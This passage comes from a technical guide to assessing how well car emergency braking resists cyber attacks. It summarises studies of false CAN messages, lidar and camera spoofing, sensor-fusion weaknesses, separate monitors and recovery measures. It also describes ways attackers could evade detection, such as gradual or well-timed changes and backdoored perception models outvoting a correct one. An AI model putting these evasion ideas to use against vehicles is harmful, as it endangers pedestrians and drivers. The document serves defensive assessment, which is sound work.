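Production cars have done much worse in similar scenes. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports that cars travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) avoided only 11% of collisions with a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. Current cars are probably better, but the assessor still needs each car's result without an attack for comparison.

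Berdich and Groza simulated three kinds of false message:

- A random attack (called fuzzing) replaces the true value with a random one from the signal's normal range.
- A replay attack sends an earlier value again, 0.1 to 1 s late.
- A denial-of-service attack blocks new messages, so the receiving unit keeps using the last value.

They assumed that an intrusion detection system, which looks for malicious messages on the car's network, stops most of the attack. For random and replay attacks, the success probability p is the chance that a false value gets through in place of the true one. If the system detects 90% of false messages, p is 0.1. For denial of service, p is the share of a second for which the signal freezes, so p = 0.5 means it freezes for half a second.

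The table gives impact speeds in km/h for random attacks. The value after each arrow is the speed when the car's software also checked whether the signal was plausible.

| False signal | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration request | 29.95 → none | 43.88 → none | 43.88 → none | 55.40 → none |
| Distance to the child | none → none | 34.16 → none | 45.43 → 30.56 | 45.61 → 44.31 |
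| Relative speed | none → none | 37.87 → none | 43.56 → none | 49.03 → 49.03 |

The deceleration request was the most dangerous signal to falsify, probably because it goes straight to the unit that operates the brakes. False distances and speeds first pass through the AEB controller, which may already have begun to brake. Random values for the throttle, the car's own speed and the road's curvature caused no collisions.

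Replay attacks caused collisions only at p = 0.5, where replaying the distance led to an impact at 43.44 km/h and replaying the relative speed led to one at 30.45 km/h. Freezing the relative speed or the deceleration request for 0.5 s led to impacts at about 16 to 17 km/h, while freezing either for 0.2 s caused no collision.

### From impact speed to injury

Berdich and Groza converted these speeds into likely injuries using curves from two earlier studies, published in 2001 and 2010. The curves differ in the speed at which the most likely outcome changes.

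| Most likely outcome for the pedestrian | 2001 curve | 2010 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Light injury | below 37 km/h | below 30 km/h |
| Severe injury | 37–67 km/h | 30–47 km/h |
| Death | above 67 km/h | above 47 km/h |

The impact at 55.40 km/h is therefore probably fatal according to the 2010 curve but not the 2001 one. The impact at 34.16 km/h is severe on one curve and light on the other. Estimates vary even more across the wider literature. Berdich and Groza cite a review in which estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h ranged from 7% to 85%, with older studies tending to give higher figures.

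The 2001 curve also fits this scenario poorly because it applies to adults aged 15 to 59, while the simulated pedestrian is a child. In British casualty data analysed in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, the odds that an injury was serious or fatal were about 3.3 times as high for pedestrians over 75 as for children up to 5. The odds were also about 16% higher for pedestrians hit by large SUVs than for those hit by other cars. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* reports that the car's turning angle and the way the person lands also affect head injuries.

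Classifying an impact by its most likely outcome can also understate the danger. The 2001 curve gives a 70% chance of light injury at 29.95 km/h, so the chance of a worse injury could be up to 30%. ISO 26262 assigns its second-highest severity class once the chance of severe injury exceeds 10%. An assessor should therefore report the impact speed, the full range of likely injuries, and the curve used to estimate them.

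### What the plausibility checks prevent

For the deceleration request, the check compares each value with the previous one. If the change is too large, the software keeps using the old value. This prevented every collision caused by random deceleration values, but in three of the four cases the car stopped only 22 cm from the child. A slightly slower brake response could have used up that distance. Berdich and Groza accept that a badly chosen limit can delay a genuine signal by 0.1 s. They consider this insignificant, but at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m in that time.

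Distance and relative speed need a different rule because they can change suddenly when a child appears. The software rejects a large change only if the value has increased, since a false increase in distance could delay braking. This rule worked at low values of p but barely helped at p = 0.5, when about half the values were false.

The rule accepts sudden decreases in distance, so it gives little protection against a false message that reports an obstacle just ahead of the car. Berdich and Groza didn't test for false braking. They also didn't test the checks against an attacker who changes the values gradually, as in the stealthy lane-keeping attack described earlier.

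### Whether 97.5% detection is enough

Berdich and Groza conclude that detecting 97.5% of random false messages would be acceptable, as would losing communication for less than 500 ms. Their results don't support either figure well. A detection rate of 97.5% corresponds to p = 0.025, but the lowest value they simulated was 0.05, which led to an impact at 30 km/h. Losing communication for 200 ms was harmless and losing it for 500 ms caused collisions, but they tested nothing in between.

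The study also reports only one result for each combination of signal, attack and p. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 s, and in one run at p = 0.1 the car hit the child after 15 steps (1.5 s). If each step has an independent chance p of being attacked, 46% of 15-step runs at p = 0.05 would contain no false values, as would 68% at p = 0.025, so the result of a single run depends heavily on luck. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs at p = 0.025 end in a collision would require about 300 runs without a collision.

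Several results are identical at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, including the impact at 43.88 km/h. This suggests that Berdich and Groza reused the same random numbers. If so, the results in each row are not independent.

The assumption that false messages get through at random is a more basic problem, because an attacker can wait until AEB starts to brake or choose messages that the detection system tends to miss. In the stealthy lane-keeping attack, no monitor flagged more than 2.4% of the samples, so p would have been at least 0.976. A system that detects 97.5% of random values could still miss nearly all of such an attack.

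The figure also comes from a single traffic scene and covers only false CAN messages. Berdich and Groza excluded corrupted radar and camera units, so it doesn't give an acceptable rate for spoofed echoes or deceptive images. Their procedure is more useful than the figure, because a manufacturer can decide how much harm is tolerable, find the highest p that stays within that limit across many scenes and attacks, and set the detection target accordingly.

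### Lidar errors that reach the braking controller

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, altered the list of objects that lidar software passes to AEB and adaptive cruise control. They simulated six kinds of driving scene, such as highway traffic and a car cutting in, with AEB set to brake when the time to collision fell below 1.2 s. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of 720 runs without false data, always for a real hazard. The table shows the highway results when they introduced errors.

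| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | collision in 27.3% of runs, with braking 0.6 s late on average |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Phantom obstacle appears | emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |

The collisions happened after the hidden vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and started its assessment again. Most false braking came from very brief phantoms, 72.6% of which lasted less than 0.3 s.

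Ganiuly and colleagues then changed the controller but not the lidar software. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames cut false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4%, while journeys took 6.8% longer. They don't report how much the three-frame rule delayed braking for real obstacles.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The shortest time to collision in the runs without errors was 1.6 s, yet AEB braked in some of them although its threshold was 1.2 s. If the car overestimates distance by 20% but measures speed correctly, it should brake when the true time to collision is 1.0 s, which is 0.2 s late, not 0.5 s. The controller's estimates may differ from the true values used to evaluate it, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancies. The results are good evidence of how these failures arise,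 but weaker evidence of how often they would occur. Since the errors went directly into the object list, the experiment also didn't test whether a real attack could produce them.

### Searching for perception errors that affect braking

Most perception errors don't cause a collision, so testing them all in a closed loop would waste time. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a way to find the ones that do. Falsification means searching for a case that breaks a stated requirement, such as "the car never touches the obstacle".

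In their method, the analyst first simulates AEB with two imaginary detectors, one always right and one always wrong, over a range of starting speeds and distances. Perception errors don't decide the outcome when the car crashes even with the perfect detector or stops even with the one that is always wrong. The remaining combinations of speed and distance form the "region of uncertainty", where the detector's output can determine whether the car crashes. The analyst searches for images the detector misreads only in this region, then runs the complete simulation to see whether each error causes a collision.

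In a simulation by Dreossi and colleagues, AEB relied on radar for obstacles within 30 m and on a camera beyond that. They varied the brightness of the image and the position of a stationary car ahead. At 25 mph (40 km/h), failing to recognise the car from 40 m away led to a collision, but the same error at 45 m didn't. Another image-recognition network failed to recognise a car less than 5 m away, which made no difference because AEB was already using radar.

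The example shows how the method works but provides little evidence about modern cars. At 25 mph, a car that starts braking 30 m from an obstacle needs a deceleration of only 2.1 m/s² to stop in time, so a collision under these conditions suggests that the simulated system braked late or weakly.

An assessor can search for dangerous cases by varying how long the attack hides an obstacle or how far it shifts the obstacle's apparent position. In the earlier braking example, the search could start with gaps just over 0.43 s. Failing to find a dangerous case doesn't prove that none exists.

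### Which results to report

An assessor should report at least four measures, each with and without the attack.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Avoidance rate | share of approaches to a real obstacle that end without contact |
| Impact speed | speed at contact in every run that ends in a collision |
| False-braking rate | share of harmless approaches in which AEB brakes hard, with the speed lost each time |
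| Following-car risk | share of false-braking events in which a car behind would hit, and its impact speed |

Avoidance rate and impact speed should be reported together. An attack that turns ten safe stops into collisions at 5 km/h has a worse avoidance rate than one that causes a single collision at 55 km/h, but it may be less dangerous. Stopping distance is also useful when no collision occurs. *CyFence* (2025) simulates two attacks on a car's anti-lock brakes at 126 km/h. Both falsified the same control value, but one added 0.76 m to the braking distance and the other 27.81 m.

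Whether false braking causes a rear-end collision depends on the gap between the cars, the reaction time of the driver behind and how much speed the front car loses. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time. For example, if false braking at 9 m/s² stops a car from 50 km/h and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s, that driver needs a gap of at least 20.8 m to avoid a collision. With a gap of 16.7 m (1.2 s), the second car hits the first at about 31 km/h. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, the time gap fell below 1.2 s after 38.7% of false-braking events.

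Collision counts can also miss effects on surrounding traffic. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 76 kinds of attack on messages between vehicles. False speed reports raised collisions from 66 to 105. When they combined all the attacks, collisions stayed at 66, but encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 s rose from 794 to 859. In one case, a false message caused a vehicle to move off, and its truthful report of that movement then caused another vehicle to accelerate. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random numbers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

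The simulated driver can change all these results. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, the simulated driver normally takes 2.5 s to react to a warning or a visible hazard. At 50 km/h, the car covers 35 m in that time, about twice the distance at which AEB starts braking in the earlier example. The driver can therefore help only if the warning comes much earlier or the danger develops slowly. The assessor should run each test with an attentive driver and with one who doesn't react, and report the results separately.

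## Detecting an attack, braking safely under doubt and recovering

An attack that would otherwise cause a collision may do no harm if the car responds in time. The car has to detect that something is wrong, decide whether to brake, fall back on inputs that are still reliable, restore normal operation and report what happened.

Deciding whether to brake is the hardest part. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the radar detects nothing, an attacker may have projected a fake pedestrian to make the car brake, or may have hidden a real pedestrian's radar echo to keep the car from braking. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those readings will be wrong in one of them.

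### Noticing that something is wrong

*Resilient Shield* (Strandberg, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2021) derives protective techniques from published attacks on vehicles. It distinguishes specification-based detection, which looks for known kinds of abnormal behaviour, from anomaly-based detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour. Anomaly-based detection can catch new attacks, but only if its model of normal behaviour is accurate.

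Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried anomaly detection on a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle, while a laser blinded its depth camera. In one test, the detector missed none of 13,902 attack samples and wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones (3.98%). But on their full dataset of about 89,000 samples, the same type of detector missed 10.6% of attack samples, so the choice of test data probably contributed to the perfect detection rate in the first test.

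Even a 3.98% false alarm rate is high. At ten samples a second, it would mean about 24 false alarms a minute, so a car could not change its braking after each alarm. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help but would use up time that AEB may need.

Comparing sensors is another way to detect an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring disagreement by dividing the difference between the camera and radar distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera puts an obstacle at 33 m with an uncertainty of 2 m, and the radar puts it at 17 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, the disagreement is 16 / 2.5 = 6.4. Ordinary measurement noise would rarely produce such a large value.

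This number doesn't show which sensor is wrong. To find out, Zhou, Wu and colleagues propose comparing each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. If the obstacle was 20 m away 0.2 s ago and the car is approaching it at 50 km/h, it should now be 17.2 m away, which supports the radar. They have not tested this idea. It could fail when a pedestrian has just stepped out, because there are no earlier readings to compare with, or when an attacker changes the readings gradually, because the predictions then shift too.

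### What each fusion rule does to missed and false braking

The car also needs a rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose the camera misses 2% of real obstacles and mistakes 0.1% of harmless objects for obstacles, while the radar misses 5% and mistakes 0.5%. If these errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle fails to brake in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of emergencies, compared with 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% for a car that brakes only when both detect it.

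A weighted rule might give the camera a weight of 0.7 and the radar 0.3, and have the car brake when the sensors reporting an obstacle have a combined weight of at least 0.5. If each sensor reports only yes or no, the car brakes only when the camera reports an obstacle, whatever the radar reports. The last rule in the table adds a lidar that misses 3% of obstacles and mistakes 0.2% of harmless objects for obstacles. Under this rule, the car brakes when any two sensors report an obstacle.

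| Car brakes when | Missed braking | False braking | Missed braking if an attacker blinds the camera to the obstacle | False braking if an attacker shows the camera a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either sensor detects an obstacle | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% | 100% |
| both sensors detect it | 6.9% | 0.0005% | 100% | 0.5% |
| the weighted total reaches 0.5 | 2% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| two of three sensors detect it | 0.3% | 0.0017% | 7.9% | 0.7% |

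Carmakers have a strong reason to require sensors to agree before the car brakes, because this reduces false braking in ordinary traffic. If a car passes 100,000 harmless objects for each real emergency, as in the earlier example, the first rule causes about 600 false brakings per emergency, while the second causes only one for every two emergencies. But requiring agreement also allows an attacker to prevent braking by deceiving one sensor.

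The weighted rule has the same weakness when the sensors report confidence scores instead of yes or no. If an attack lowers the camera's score for a real pedestrian to 0.1, the total can't exceed 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, however certain the radar is.

Real fusion networks seem to have the same weakness. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on recorded drives, attacking one sensor at a time. The strongest blurring of the camera image cut the detection score of one model, CRN, by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by about 3%. They explain that such models usually look for possible objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match. Radar can then refine the position of an object the camera has found, but can do little to detect one the camera has missed.

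The comparison probably understates the danger of radar attacks. The researchers blurred whole images but measured radar attacks by the percentage of points added or removed across a scene. An attacker who removed only the few points from one stopped car would hardly change a model's average score, yet might prevent the approaching car from braking.

### Why several sensors may fail together

The figures for two-of-three voting look good because they assume independent errors. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

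In their simplified example, three sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate the failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The probability that at least two fail is:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing only the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters. This reduction in testing is the method's main advantage, and it depends on the sensors failing independently.

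If a shared cause such as fog or a power fault disabled two of the sensors in one encounter in 1,000, the combined failure rate would be at least 0.1%, about 90 times the estimate. Sharing a computer, a software library or a training dataset can also make sensors fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars (2017)* also combines subsystems by majority, but requires only a one-sided form of independence, which limits how much more often they fail together than they would by chance.

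A single attacker who deceives several sensors at once breaks even this weaker assumption. The system in the BMW example misses only about 0.5% of pedestrians when one sensor is deceived, but all of them when two are. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Chen, Liu and Li, 2021) describes an attack that used a single physical object to deceive both sensors, with a success rate above 90% across several object types and fusion methods. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes another attack in which one type of object deceived camera, radar and lidar together.

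An assessor should therefore identify what each pair of sensors has in common, and test attacks on the pair as well as on each sensor. Using different kinds of sensor still helps, because an object that deceives several kinds is harder to design and place than one that deceives only a camera. But the assessor can't multiply the success rates of separate attacks to estimate the success rate of a joint attack.

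### Braking gently while the doubt lasts

A car can brake partially instead of fully or not at all. In the earlier example, AEB on a car travelling at 50 km/h starts full braking 16.7 m from an obstacle. Suppose the sensor readings conflict at that moment and the car needs 0.7 s to resolve the conflict.

| Response during the 0.7 s | Impact speed if the obstacle is real | Speed lost if it is a phantom |
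|---|---|---|
| no braking | 30 km/h | none |
| gentle braking at 2.4 m/s² | 13 km/h | 6 km/h |
| full braking at 9 m/s² | no impact | 23 km/h |

The gentle braking in this example is just below the limit in the US false-braking tests. It reduces the harm from a wrong guess in either direction, so it is a good choice when the car can't tell which sensor is right. But it doesn't prevent the collision, so the car should start resolving sensor disagreements well before the last moment for full braking. An attacker could also trigger gentle braking repeatedly, and the assessor should check how this affects the traffic behind.

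### Which interventions prevented accidents in simulation

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* compares several protective measures in simulations of OpenPilot. The car travelled at 50 mph (80 km/h) towards slower traffic in six situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or braking to a stop. The researchers altered the neural network's output by amounts taken from earlier patch attacks, rather than displaying patches. One alteration made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 m farther away, another changed the curvature of the car's intended path by 3%, and the third combined the two.

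Without intervention, all 120 runs for each kind of attack ended in an accident. The researchers then added three kinds of protection: a simulated driver who braked or steered after a 2.5 s reaction time, command checks that limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s², and AEB that used either the attacked data or an independent source. The table shows the share of accidents prevented.

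| Protection | False distance | False path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command checks | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| AEB on attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| AEB on independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, checks and AEB on attacked data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, checks and AEB on independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

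When AEB shared the attacked data, its success rate against false distances fell from 100% to 19.2%, less than half the rate for the driver alone. In the earlier study of altered camera images in OpenPilot, AEB on shared data prevented no additional accidents. Both results suggest that assessors should give AEB little credit as a safeguard against attacks on sensors it uses.

The 100% is probably too optimistic for production cars. Under the published formula, AEB applies 90% of its braking force at 50 mph once the time to collision falls below 5.9 s. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 30 mph, the gap at that point is still 53 m, and hard braking would use only about 4.4 m of it to match the other vehicle's speed. Braking this early in real traffic would constantly annoy drivers. In the earlier study, AEB with its own camera was much less effective.

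The researchers also tested a trained controller that took over when OpenPilot's commands looked abnormal. When the attack supplied false distances, the controller prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

Protective measures can also interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but only 50% to 51.7% were prevented when AEB and the command checks were also active. The researchers attribute this drop to AEB, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver when steering was needed. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because the driver and the command checks without AEB prevented only 38.3%, so adding AEB improved the rate. The command checks may have caused more of the drop than AEB did, and a run with the driver and AEB but no checks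 would help settle this.

These results come only from simulation. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, so some accidents in the attacked runs might have happened anyway. The assessor should test each measure alone and in combination, because a measure that works well alone may weaken another.

### A separate monitor with its own lidar

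If shared data is the weakness, a car can have a second braking system with its own sensor. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for an automated research vehicle. This second system has a low-mounted lidar and a small computer, and it can apply the brakes. It receives the main system's planned path, works out the strip of road that the car's body will pass over, and ignores everything outside that strip.

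The monitor brakes if an object blocks this strip too close to the car, or if the object's movement shows that little time is left to brake. It follows fixed rules, and in most cases the danger must persist for two or three lidar scans before it brakes. In a simulation of bends and straight roads with an obstacle at the edge of the car's path, the monitor detected every obstacle in time to stop. With a simpler, four-sided zone, the car collided in 36.1% of runs.

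Pan and colleagues then simulated the braking decision 200,000 times in each of two situations, at speeds of 3 to 30 km/h. Recall is the share of avoidable collisions in which the monitor commanded braking.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Target crosses the path |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Recall | 99.95% | 75.80% |
| False commands when no collision was coming | 4 of 18 | 799 of 71,497 (1.12%) |

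The monitor is very good at the first task, although 18 harmless cases are far too few to estimate its false-braking rate. Crossing targets are harder because the monitor can't detect them until they enter the strip. Pan and colleagues set it to avoid unnecessary stops and expect the main system to handle targets that are visible for longer. That is reasonable for a last resort, but it means the monitor can't replace a main system that an attacker has disabled.

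The 75.80% figure also overstates the protection because it counts brake commands, not avoided collisions. In the crossing tests, the average command came 0.35 s before impact and left 0.048 s to begin full braking, but the simulated brakes took 0.2 s to start responding. Many commands probably came too late to prevent contact. The 1.12% false-alarm rate could matter too, because a car that met ten similar but harmless crossings a day would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every nine days.

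Nobody tested this monitor against attacks. A mirror or laser that creates false lidar points might cause false braking, because the monitor has no second sensor to check them against. A compromised main system could also send a false planned path and so move the monitored strip away from the obstacle. *The Safety Shell (2023)* compares architectures with several channels, including one with two different safety channels beside the main one. This design makes errors in the main channel easier to detect, provided that they don't occur in the safety channels at the same time.

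### Restoring altered software

Changed software is easier to detect than a false sensor reading, because the car can compare it with a trusted copy. Tsai and colleagues stored the correct hash of the QCar's perception model and its settings, and had the car recalculate the hash every 1, 3 or 5 s. When the hashes differed, the car switched to a trusted backup module and restored the original files.

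The car detected every alteration at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s. In one run, it detected the tampering within 0.030 s and restored the trusted configuration in 0.002 s. In another, it kept driving using the backup module and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. Continuing to drive is often better than making an emergency stop whenever tampering is detected, because an attacker could then cause false braking just by altering a file.

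The 0.030 s detection delay can't be the worst case if the car checks its files at fixed intervals. With a check every 5 s, an alteration made just after one check could go unnoticed for almost 5 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 69 m. The reported attack began at exactly 25.00 s, so it may have coincided with a check. An assessor should make alterations at random moments and report the longest delay.

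The small test vehicle reached only 6.3 km/h, so the tests provide little evidence about braking distance at road speeds, tyre grip or following traffic. A full-size car also has many more programs to check. Tsai and colleagues accept that constantly hashing all of them may be impractical, and suggest checking only safety-critical files, at staggered times or after events such as an update.

Hash checks can't detect an attack that leaves the files unchanged, such as a deceptive image or an alteration to the copy of the model running in memory. Someone with control of the computer might also disable the check or replace the trusted hash. Strandberg and colleagues warn that attackers may modify the saved state a system returns to. Even restoring a genuine older version may reopen a security hole that a later update closed.

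### Choosing a fallback and telling the driver

The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong and how certain the car is about it.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor and keep AEB on | that sensor is clearly at fault | an attacker may make the car ignore the correct sensor |
| Warn the driver and brake gently | a disagreement is brief and unexplained | less protection in a real emergency |
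| Switch to backup perception software | the main network is altered or unreliable | the backup may detect less |
| Switch AEB off and tell the driver | dangerous false braking continues and nothing else stops it | no automatic braking in an emergency |

*Connected Dependability Cage (2026)* combines two of these fallbacks. A voter compares several trained perception models and excludes any inconsistent ones. If that isn't enough, the car can use a separate perception path without AI. Strandberg and colleagues caution that attackers may exploit voting. If two of three models share a backdoor, for example, they could outvote the one that correctly detects a pedestrian.

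A fallback must also end at the right time. Suppose a car switches AEB off for 10 s after each suspicious reading. At 50 km/h, a one-second attack would leave it without AEB for 139 m. If the car restores AEB as soon as the readings look normal, an intermittent attack could switch the function on and off repeatedly. The assessor should test brief and intermittent attacks, and include a real obstacle just after each one.

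Drivers need to be warned when AEB is off, but the warning gives limited protection. It can prompt them to leave more room before the next emergency, but it is little use once an emergency has begun. The message should identify the missing function, since few people would know what to do about a "possible cyber attack". Drivers would also learn to ignore the warning if false alarms were frequent.

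### A fleet that lost AEB for a day

A Tesla recall, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), shows how a manufacturer can use these measures across a fleet. A software fault rather than an attack caused the problem, but a malicious update could have a similar effect.

| Date in October 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23, late evening | Tesla releases an update to drivers testing its self-driving software |
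| 24, morning | customers begin to report false collision warnings and false braking |
| 24, within hours | Tesla cancels pending installations and, on affected cars, disables warnings and AEB or returns to an earlier version |
| 24, evening | engineers reproduce the fault and write a correction |
| 25, morning | Tesla begins sending out the correction and switches AEB back on in cars that have installed it |
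| 29 | all but 17 of 11,704 cars have the correction or a later version |

The fault interrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks then ran less consistently and miscalculated other vehicles' speeds. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Switching AEB off was probably right here, because the false braking was real and the outage was short. Disabling it on more cars or for longer would cause more crashes. Suppose a car with working AEB hits the vehicle ahead once in 200 years of driving, and losing AEB doubles that rate, as the PARTS data suggest. Disabling AEB on 11,704 cars for a day would then cause about 0.16 additional crashes on average, and disabling it on a million cars for 30 days would cause about 410. A manufacturer should estimate the additional crashes before an incident and compare them with the harm from false braking,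 because it will have little time to do so afterwards.

The speed of this response may be hard to match. The drivers had volunteered to test new software, so they were probably quicker than most to report problems and install updates. The fault was also reproducible within a day. If the cause were a backdoor in a neural network, the manufacturer might have to find the poisoned data, retrain the network and repeat the safety tests, which could leave AEB unavailable for much longer.

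### Event logs, fleet monitoring and urgent updates

Customers noticed the Tesla fault because false braking is obvious. A car that fails to detect an obstacle may record nothing unusual, and if the driver brakes in time, nobody reports the failure. The log should therefore include every AEB intervention and occasions when the driver brakes hard but AEB has detected no danger.

For each event, investigators need the same stage-by-stage data that an assessor records in a track test, from several seconds before the event to several seconds after, along with the software version and its hash. Strandberg and colleagues recommend secure logging because attackers may delete or alter records to hide what they did. They found no published vehicle attack that clearly did this, but they expect such attacks to become more common. Promptly sending the manufacturer a copy of the records of serious events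 would make the data harder to erase.

Data from many cars can also help identify the cause of false braking. False braking by different cars at one place suggests a roadside attack or a confusing scene. If it begins across the country after an update, the software is the more likely cause. If it affects only one car, a damaged sensor or an intrusion into that car is more plausible.

Suppose 2,000 cars of a model pass a junction each day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of braking falsely there. Three false brakings in one day would happen there by chance about once in 750,000 days. A manufacturer monitoring 100,000 such junctions would still see about one such coincidence a week, so someone has to inspect the junction or the recordings before concluding that there was an attack.

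An urgent update can itself introduce a fault or give an attacker a way in. Tesla's original fault had come from an update, and the company tested its correction overnight before sending it out. A manufacturer can limit the risk by keeping the usual signature checks, sending the correction to a small group of cars first, and comparing their missed and false braking with that of the remaining cars. An assessor can check these arrangements in an exercise that starts with a simulated report of false braking and ends when the test cars have working AEB again. The assessor should record how long each step takes and how long the cars go without AEB.

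## Assembling the assessment and judging whether it is complete

The assessor now has track results, simulations, supplier records and risk ratings, and must judge whether together they justify relying on AEB. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The SMIRK researchers published a safety case. Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach for the Assurance*, consider a similar case for vehicle cyber security but note that the two differ significantly. One obvious difference is that an attacker can look for weaknesses the argument doesn't cover.

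### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A useful claim is specific enough that a test could disprove it. "AEB is cyber resilient" is too vague. A better claim is that a car with AEB, travelling at up to 50 km/h on a dry road, never hits a crossing pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, even if someone with a month to prepare and no access to the car tries to hide the pedestrian from its sensors.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, adds explicit doubts to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. As Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain, a defeater is a reason why the argument might be wrong. The developer must either answer it or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The framework allows five kinds of step in an argument:

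| Step | Example for AEB |
|---|---|
| Make an abstract claim concrete | "resists deceptive images" becomes a limit on impact speed in listed conditions |
| Substitute a more useful claim | a claim about cars on sale becomes a claim about the test car |
| Divide a claim into parts | missed braking and false braking |
| Calculate | no collisions in 60 runs gives an upper limit on the failure rate |
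| Bring in evidence | recordings from the track |

Some steps need a side claim, which explains why the step is valid. For example, substituting the test car for cars on sale is valid only if both have the same sensors, neural network and settings. A possible defeater is that the pedestrian dummy reflects radar more strongly than a person does.

Chen and colleagues point out that developers sometimes draw up an assurance case to document decisions they have already made. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a case that lists no defeaters, or only those the developer has answered.

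Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of dividing a claim, so developers can miss whole topics. They propose dividing the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then checking six factors in each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Their subject is safety, and the six factors do not include attackers, so an AEB assessor also needs a list organised by the attacker's entry point.

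### A coverage table

The first five rows of this table cover the entry points and divide attacks from outside the car into false signals and deceptive images. The other rows cover questions that affect several entry points. The acceptance criteria are suggestions, and the assessor should add numbers to them before testing begins.

| Subject | Question | Evidence required | Acceptance criterion | Sign of weak evidence |
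|---|---|---|---|---|
| False radar and lidar signals | Can someone create or hide an obstacle for long enough to affect braking? | track runs with all sensors working, and matched runs without the attack | no added collisions and no hard braking for phantoms, within the stated attacker budget | tests of one sensor alone |
| Deceptive images and lights | Can a pattern, projection or lamp do the same? | a search on the car's own network, then track runs by day and night | as above, with every gap in detection shorter than the braking margin | success counted per frame |
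| Learned component | Could someone have tampered with the data, training or model? | records of data and labels, reviewed training code, the hash from the car | a known source for all data and starting weights | a valid signature and nothing else |
| CAN bus | Can forged, altered or blocked messages affect braking? | closed-loop tests with gradual and well-timed changes | impact speed and false braking stay within set limits | tests with random messages only |
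| Software and updates | Can a bad update weaken AEB across a fleet? | attempts to install altered files, and a recovery exercise | no altered file runs | tests of genuine updates only |
| Supplier evidence | Can an outsider confirm the supplier's results? | test data, and access to the model for an auditor | the auditor can repeat the main results | a letter saying that the part complies |
| Combined attacks | Does one attack remove the protection against another? | tests of attacks that affect the same sensor, computer or fallback | same limits as for single attacks | multiplied success rates |
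| Recovery time | When does AEB work again? | a real obstacle during and just after an attack | recovery within a time set beforehand | only detection time recorded |
| Other road users | Who else could be hurt? | tests with following traffic, cyclists and pedestrians | no added collisions at stated following distances | an otherwise empty road |
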